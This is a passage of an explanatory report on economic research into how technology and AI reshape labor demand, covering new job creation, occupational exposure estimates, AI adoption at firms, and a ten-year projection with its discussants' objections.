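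The nearest thing to a test of how quickly new work appears is the US government's funding of large manufacturing plants during the Second World War. Autor and colleagues compared counties that received new plants worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not. In 1940 the two groups had the same share of workers in new work. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and the difference was about twice as large within manufacturing. Nearly all of the extra new work was linked to technology. People who already had jobs in those counties in 1940 were 0.4 percentage points more likely to be doing new work ten years later, so local workers got much of it.

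New work can therefore appear within a decade of a surge in demand, and existing residents can move into it. But the effect was small compared with the 7.2 percent of all workers who did new work in 1950, and it followed a large increase in demand for factory labor. That makes it weak evidence about how quickly new work would reach people who had just lost their jobs to a technology.

Job titles that entered the index in the 1930s employed 2.6 percent of workers by 1940, and those that entered in the 1940s employed about 5 percent by 1950. The 18.3 percent in recent surveys built up over roughly five decades, an average of a little under 4 percent of workers per decade. Autor and colleagues caution that new work need not build up at a steady rate, but there is no sign in these figures that new titles could absorb a large part of the workforce within a few years.

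The decline of exposed occupations has also been slow. Liu and colleagues measured each occupation's exposure over ten years and followed its employment for much longer. The effects of exposure grew for about five decades and then leveled off, though the estimates are less precise over longer periods. They conclude that their ten- and twenty-year estimates probably understate how much technology eventually shifts employment. A ten-year forecast of AI's effects on jobs could be right about that decade and still miss much of the eventual change.

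### If AI spreads faster than earlier technologies

This decline was slow partly because firms took a long time to adopt new inventions. In the discussion of the paper by Liu and colleagues, John Haltiwanger noted that the barcode was patented in 1952 but took several decades to transform retailing. Katharine Abraham gave factory electrification as another example and said that firms often have to invest heavily before they can use a new technology. She asked whether AI would need similar investment, and pointed out that faster adoption could be more disruptive for the workers affected. Once a technology is adopted, jobs can disappear quickly. Autor and colleagues note that the number of telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade in cities that adopted the new switching technology.

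The speed of adoption matters even if the total number of jobs lost stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that a technology will eventually remove 20 million jobs and that new work adds 4 million jobs every decade. With slow adoption, the losses take fifty years, and new work adds 20 million jobs in that time, enough to offset them. With fast adoption, the losses take twenty years, and new work adds only 8 million.

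| Years | Jobs lost, slow adoption | Jobs lost, fast adoption | New jobs | Gap, slow adoption | Gap, fast adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| 30 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| 40 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, the number of new jobs eventually matches the number lost. With fast adoption, however, the gap between lost and new jobs reaches 12 million after twenty years and takes another thirty to close. Over the whole period, this adds up to a shortfall of 300 million years of work in new jobs, or 15 years for each job lost. The gap shows how many people would need to find work in existing occupations. Many would find it, so the gap is not a forecast of unemployment.

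The example assumes that displacement speeds up while new work keeps its old pace, but AI might well speed up both. If new work grew to 7 million jobs a decade, the gap would peak at 6 million and close before the thirtieth year. The patent evidence gives some reason to doubt that new work would keep up. On the estimate for 1980 to 2018, an occupation with twice as many labor-augmenting patents as another gains only about 10 percent more new job titles in a decade. But that estimate compares occupations with one another, and the total number of new titles could respond more strongly to invention.

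### Whether people will do the new tasks

The argument so far rests on the assumption that people will do the new work. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the idea that new tasks restore the demand for labor that automation removes. Autor and colleagues explain that if no new tasks appeared, machines would take over more and more of the existing ones, and people would crowd into the few left. Labor's share of national income would mostly fall. But the variety of work has grown, and labor's share has risen in some decades and fallen in others. In the United States it has fallen by about a tenth since the early 2000s, so new work has not always been enough to offset automation.

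New tasks restore demand for labor only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines, at least for a while. That was fairly safe to assume when engineers had to design a machine for each task, usually after people had worked out how to do the task. A sufficiently general AI system might do a new task as soon as someone thought of it. New tasks would then raise output without raising demand for workers. The economist Daniel Susskind describes the extreme case, in which machines take over more and more tasks and labor's share of income falls toward zero. People could still work, but Autor and colleagues note that their pay would fall to what it costs to have machines do the same work, which may be less than they need to live on.

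The long record of new job titles is weaker evidence against this possibility than it looks. The census index lists only jobs that people report doing, so it would omit any new task that machines did from the start. Autor and colleagues think it quite plausible that labor-saving inventions create new tasks for machines, but they cannot measure those tasks. Their data show that people have done a great deal of new work, but not what share of all new tasks went to people or whether that share has been falling.

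The best reply comes from the scarcity explanation for the pay premium. According to Autor and colleagues, expertise has market value when production requires it and few people have it. If AI can do most of a new job but not all of it, people who can do the rest may be scarce and well paid. This argument applies only to expertise that AI cannot supply cheaply, because an AI system with that expertise would end the scarcity without anyone being trained. The disagreement is therefore about how much new work will require something that AI lacks or that customers want from a person.

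Some new work will probably still go to people. About two-thirds of the people now doing new work have job titles that are not linked to technology. They include drama therapists, whose clients may well prefer a human. But this kind of new work carries a wage premium of only about 1 percent. If AI took over the technology-linked specialties and left people the rest, new work could keep appearing while paying little more than the work it replaced.

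## What the findings project for AI, and where the projection may fail

Seegmiller and his co-authors have applied their approach to AI in two papers. In one, they measure what happened to jobs at companies that adopted AI before chatbots became common, and in the other, they project AI's effects on jobs over the next ten years.

### AI in companies before ChatGPT

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) studies publicly traded American companies, mainly from 2014 to 2023. Patents would miss much of the AI these companies use, because companies often combine standard algorithms with their own data, and such combinations are hard to patent. The researchers instead used about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job postings. A language model searched the profiles for employees who described building AI systems for their employer, and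 extracted more than a million uses of AI, such as forecasting fraud in car and home lending at JPMorgan. The researchers matched these uses to about 20,000 tasks in O*NET. Two accountants can therefore have different exposure to AI if their employers use it for different purposes.

AI does seem to have taken over the matched tasks. After a task's exposure rose by one standard deviation, a firm's demand for the related skills, as measured in its job postings, was about 2 percent lower relative to other tasks in the same occupation. This is more direct evidence of replacement than the patent papers provide, because it concerns demand for the task itself and not only employment in the whole occupation.

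Companies that adopt AI are larger and more productive than others, and large companies tend to grow more slowly, so simply comparing adopters with other companies could mislead. Hampole and colleagues therefore predict each firm's AI adoption from the universities where it hired in 2005 to 2009. Some of these universities later produced many AI specialists, which made AI cheaper to adopt for firms that already recruited there. For example, State Street hired mostly in New England, while BNY Mellon, a similar bank, hired in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. To predict which occupations a firm's AI would affect, the researchers use what other firms adopted AI to do.

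This method would fail if firms that recruited at those universities were going to grow faster anyway. But the estimates shrink only slightly when the analysis excludes the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, the 50 firms that employed the most, and the high-tech industries.

The table shows the percentage change in an occupation's employment at a firm over five years, for an increase of one standard deviation in each measure.

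| Measure | Ordinary estimates | Instrumented estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure | −5.7 to −8.7 | −10.4 to −15.6 |
| Exposure concentration | +1.3 to +1.9 | +7.5 to +9.1 |
| The firm's overall use of AI | +10 to +11 | almost +20 |

These effects largely canceled out. Mean exposure alone would have cut the best-paid occupations' share of employment by about 7 percent over five years. But AI affected only some of the tasks in these jobs, and the jobs were more common at firms that adopted AI and grew. On balance, the best-paid occupations gained about 3 percent, and those in the middle 60 percent of the pay range hardly changed. Among occupational groups, business and financial occupations lost 2.2 percent and legal occupations gained 7.6 percent. Food preparation lost 4.6 percent, mainly because its employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly. In all, AI explains about 14 to 16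 percent of the differences in employment growth between occupations.

*The AI Tidal Wave Doesn't Have to Drown Workers* (Mann, 2025), Kellogg's own summary, puts AI's net effect on employment close to zero. That figure describes how jobs shifted between occupations rather than the total number of jobs, because these estimates also have a missing intercept.

There are two reasons to doubt that the offsets will be as large in future. First, the benefit from concentration is large only in the instrumented estimates. Second, the benefit from a firm's use of AI is estimated by comparing adopters with other firms. Adopters may have grown partly by taking customers from rivals, an advantage they would lose if every firm adopted AI.

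The study also covers mostly older kinds of AI, such as forecasting and fraud detection. Hampole and colleagues expect the same economic forces to apply to generative AI, but they expect it to affect different tasks. Legal occupations gained partly because the earlier systems barely affected their tasks, but systems that read and write text will probably affect those tasks more.

### The projection for the next ten years

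Liu and colleagues use their model to simulate how AI could change relative labor demand over a decade. They assume that AI replaces labor only in cognitive tasks. Cognitive tasks that take less than a year to learn are fully exposed. Those that take one to five years are half exposed, so the price of AI for them falls half as much, and those that take longer are not exposed. Under these assumptions, AI affects about a third of all tasks. In the simulation, the price of AI falls by about 14 percent a year, as computer prices did from 1984 to 2015, and reaches about 22 percent of its starting level after ten years.

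The historical estimates affect the simulation mainly through ν, which measures how easily capital replaces labor within a task. Seegmiller and his coauthors set ν at 4.63 to match their results for the period since 1910. Most other inputs come from other studies or are assumptions, so the projection is not simply a continuation of past trends.

As a check, the authors replace their exposure assumptions with a measure by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and colleagues. Equitable Growth's *Navigating the research on the impacts of AI on work, workers* (2026) explains that this measure counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. The table shows both projections as percentage changes in relative demand, with the annual rates compounded over ten years.

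| Comparison | Baseline, yearly | Baseline, ten years | Eloundou measure, yearly | Eloundou measure, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High- against low-education occupations | −0.65 | −6.3 | −1.21 | −11.5 |
| Clerks and technicians against middle-skill jobs | −0.85 | −8.2 | −1.12 | −10.7 |
| Managers against middle-skill jobs | −0.59 | −5.7 | −1.05 | −10.0 |
| Sales and professional against middle-skill jobs | −0.29 | −2.9 | −0.82 | −7.9 |
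| Female- against male-dominated occupations | −0.53 | −5.2 | −0.56 | −5.5 |

The direction is the same with both measures, but the education gap is nearly twice as large with the Eloundou measure. That figure may be too high, because the measure includes tasks in which AI only helps people work faster, and the simulation treats every task in it as one in which AI replaces labor.

A relative decline of 6 percent does not necessarily mean fewer jobs. If employment in low-education occupations grew by 10 percent over the decade, employment in high-education occupations would still grow by about 3 percent.

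The projection reverses the historical effect of technology. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?*, Seegmiller says that, in some sense, "AI is turning back the clock." From 1910 to 2020, technology raised demand for the most educated fifth of occupations by about 1.1 percentage points a year relative to the least educated fifth.

Even so, educated occupations might keep growing faster than others. Between 1980 and 2020, the most educated fifth of occupations outgrew the least educated fifth by 2.0 points a year, and technology accounted for 0.9 of that. If the other causes continued to add 1.1 points and AI subtracted 0.65, the most educated occupations would still outgrow the least educated by almost half a point a year. With the Eloundou measure, their advantage would roughly disappear. This calculation is rough, since the other causes, such as rising education,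 may weaken.

The result for women's jobs surprised Michèle Tertilt at the Brookings discussion. She said that teachers, nurses and childcare workers probably spend only a few hours on tasks that AI could do, and suspected that the model gives those tasks too much weight. Papanikolaou answered that the result comes from the many women in clerical and administrative jobs, where the authors expect AI to be able to do most tasks. The projection is therefore more plausible for office clerks than for female-dominated occupations in general.

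### Whether AI will replace labor as earlier technology did

The simulation applies one value of ν to every task, but exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with lower employment only after computers spread. Even from 1960 to 2020, the estimated effect of cognitive exposure was about 40 to 70 percent the size of the effect of manual exposure, depending on the specification. If AI replaces cognitive labor only as readily as software did, the simulation probably overstates the shift away from educated workers. If AI is a closer substitute than software was, the simulation's value of ν may be about right or even too low.

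The estimates are also close to zero for 1880 to 1920, when factories, railways and electrical technology were changing the economy. Poor occupational data may explain this, but Liu and colleagues also suggest that technology may have complemented labor more then than it did later, especially skilled white-collar work. In their model, exposure has little effect on employment when ν is close to χ, the ease with which an industry replaces one occupation's output with another's. A major new technology could therefore change production without reducing demand for the most exposed occupations. They acknowledge that AI might augment some workers in this way, although their baseline assumes that it replaces them.

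### How much protection the remaining tasks give

Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit of having exposure concentrated in a few tasks to workers shifting their effort to unaffected tasks. Christina Patterson suggested that some occupations may instead have held up better because technology spared their core tasks, whether or not workers shifted their effort.

Her example was the telephone operator of the 1920s. A language model gave her a list of twelve tasks, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers, but many of them were parts of one core task, connecting calls. Automatic exchanges took over that one task, but exposure would look spread out because they affected many items on the list. Exposure would look concentrated mainly when a machine affected minor duties. If this explains the estimates, AI that took over a job's core task could eliminate the job even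 if several other tasks remained.

Schmidt replied that dividing an important task into several items rightly gives it more weight. Papanikolaou added that the study with Hampole found similar results using task weights from O*NET. These are good answers to the concern about weighting, but they don't show that workers shifted their effort. The job postings offer some support for such a shift, because in occupations where firms were still hiring, they asked less often for skills that AI could supply. It is uncertain how much this shift protected employment.

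Even if workers do shift their effort, the protection has a limit. Suppose that all of a job's tasks are equally important, that a share p of them has exposure e, and that the rest have none. Then

Mean exposure = pe

Exposure concentration = pe² − (pe)² = p(1 − p)e²

The concentration term is largest when half the tasks are exposed and falls to zero when all of them are. The next table applies this to the approximate employment equation, setting e to 1, using the simulation's parameter values and assuming no spillovers. Its figures are inferred from that equation and are not results from the paper, whose simulation solves the model exactly. Changes are in log points, which are close to percentages when small.

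| Share of tasks exposed | Effect of mean exposure | Offset from concentration | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.5 | +2.2 | −2.3 |
| 50% | −9.0 | +2.9 | −6.1 |
| 75% | −13.5 | +2.2 | −11.3 |
| 100% | −18.0 | 0 | −18.0 |

Exposing the first quarter of the tasks lowers employment by 2.3 points, while exposing the last quarter lowers it by 6.7. Evidence from jobs that technology only partly affected would therefore understate the losses if AI could do nearly everything in a job.

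Schmidt noted that technology can rarely do all of a worker's tasks. But William Kerr, drawing on work by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, pointed out that firms have an especially strong incentive to automate the last remaining task. A warehouse that needs no people can have a different layout and location, so that task may be worth automating even if doing so saves little labor by itself.

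### Robots and unexpected uses

The projected gain for less educated workers depends on the assumption that AI does not affect manual tasks. Kerr objected that companies are investing heavily in combining AI with robotics. Robot arms in restaurants could learn from one another, and self-driving vehicles use AI to handle unpredictable situations on the road. Kerr agreed that purely cognitive AI would mostly affect well-paid occupations, but he would not predict which occupations would be most at risk if robotics were included. If capable robots became cheap within the decade, the projected shift toward manual work could shrink or reverse.

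Kerr also doubted that anyone can foresee a technology's main effects from a list of tasks. In the mid-2000s, a forecaster might have guessed that smartphones would help with payments and navigation, but few would have predicted that ride-hailing would be their largest effect on the workforce. Innovations can also reduce employment without resembling any of a worker's tasks, as when solar power and batteries replace coal and reduce the need for miners.

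### What AI can do and what firms use it for

The simulation's limits on AI may be too strict for some computer work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. It has found that this length doubles every several months on tasks that mostly involve software.

METR measures how long a task takes, not how long people need to learn it, so its results do not translate directly into the simulation's categories. But software work often requires years of training, and if the trend continues, half exposure may be too low for many such tasks. Raising it would matter more than including the tasks that take over five years to learn, because those make up only about 5 percent of all tasks, compared with 32 percent for the one-to-five-year group. Treating the cognitive tasks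 in that group as fully exposed would probably increase the projected decline in relative demand for educated workers.

Slow adoption would make the shift within the decade smaller. The simulation calculates where employment settles after firms have fully adjusted to cheaper AI, and it includes no delay. In a 2018 survey that Hampole and colleagues cite, firms with 36 percent of employment among those testing AI said a lack of available talent had held back adoption. Newer systems may need fewer specialists, but firms must still reorganize work around them. METR's finding is therefore a reason to expect a larger eventual shift than in the baseline, but it doesn't indicate how much of that shift will happen in ten years.

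### Two forecasts from 2026

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of "unusually painful" disruption, as Equitable Growth reports. The patent research supports part of this warning, because earlier technologies caused lasting losses for incumbent workers, and a small number of people lost most of their earnings. But it cannot show whether AI will be unusual, because the exposure measure captures the direction of invention and not its speed. It also cannot support or rule out a particular unemployment rate, since it estimates only relative labor demand.

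Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, makes the milder forecast that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. The research is more directly relevant to this claim. Occupations have held up better when technology affected only some of their tasks, and employment at AI-using firms grew before 2023. The forecast becomes less reliable as AI takes over more of each job, particularly its core tasks. Even if it is right about the number of jobs, the people now doing them could lose earnings.
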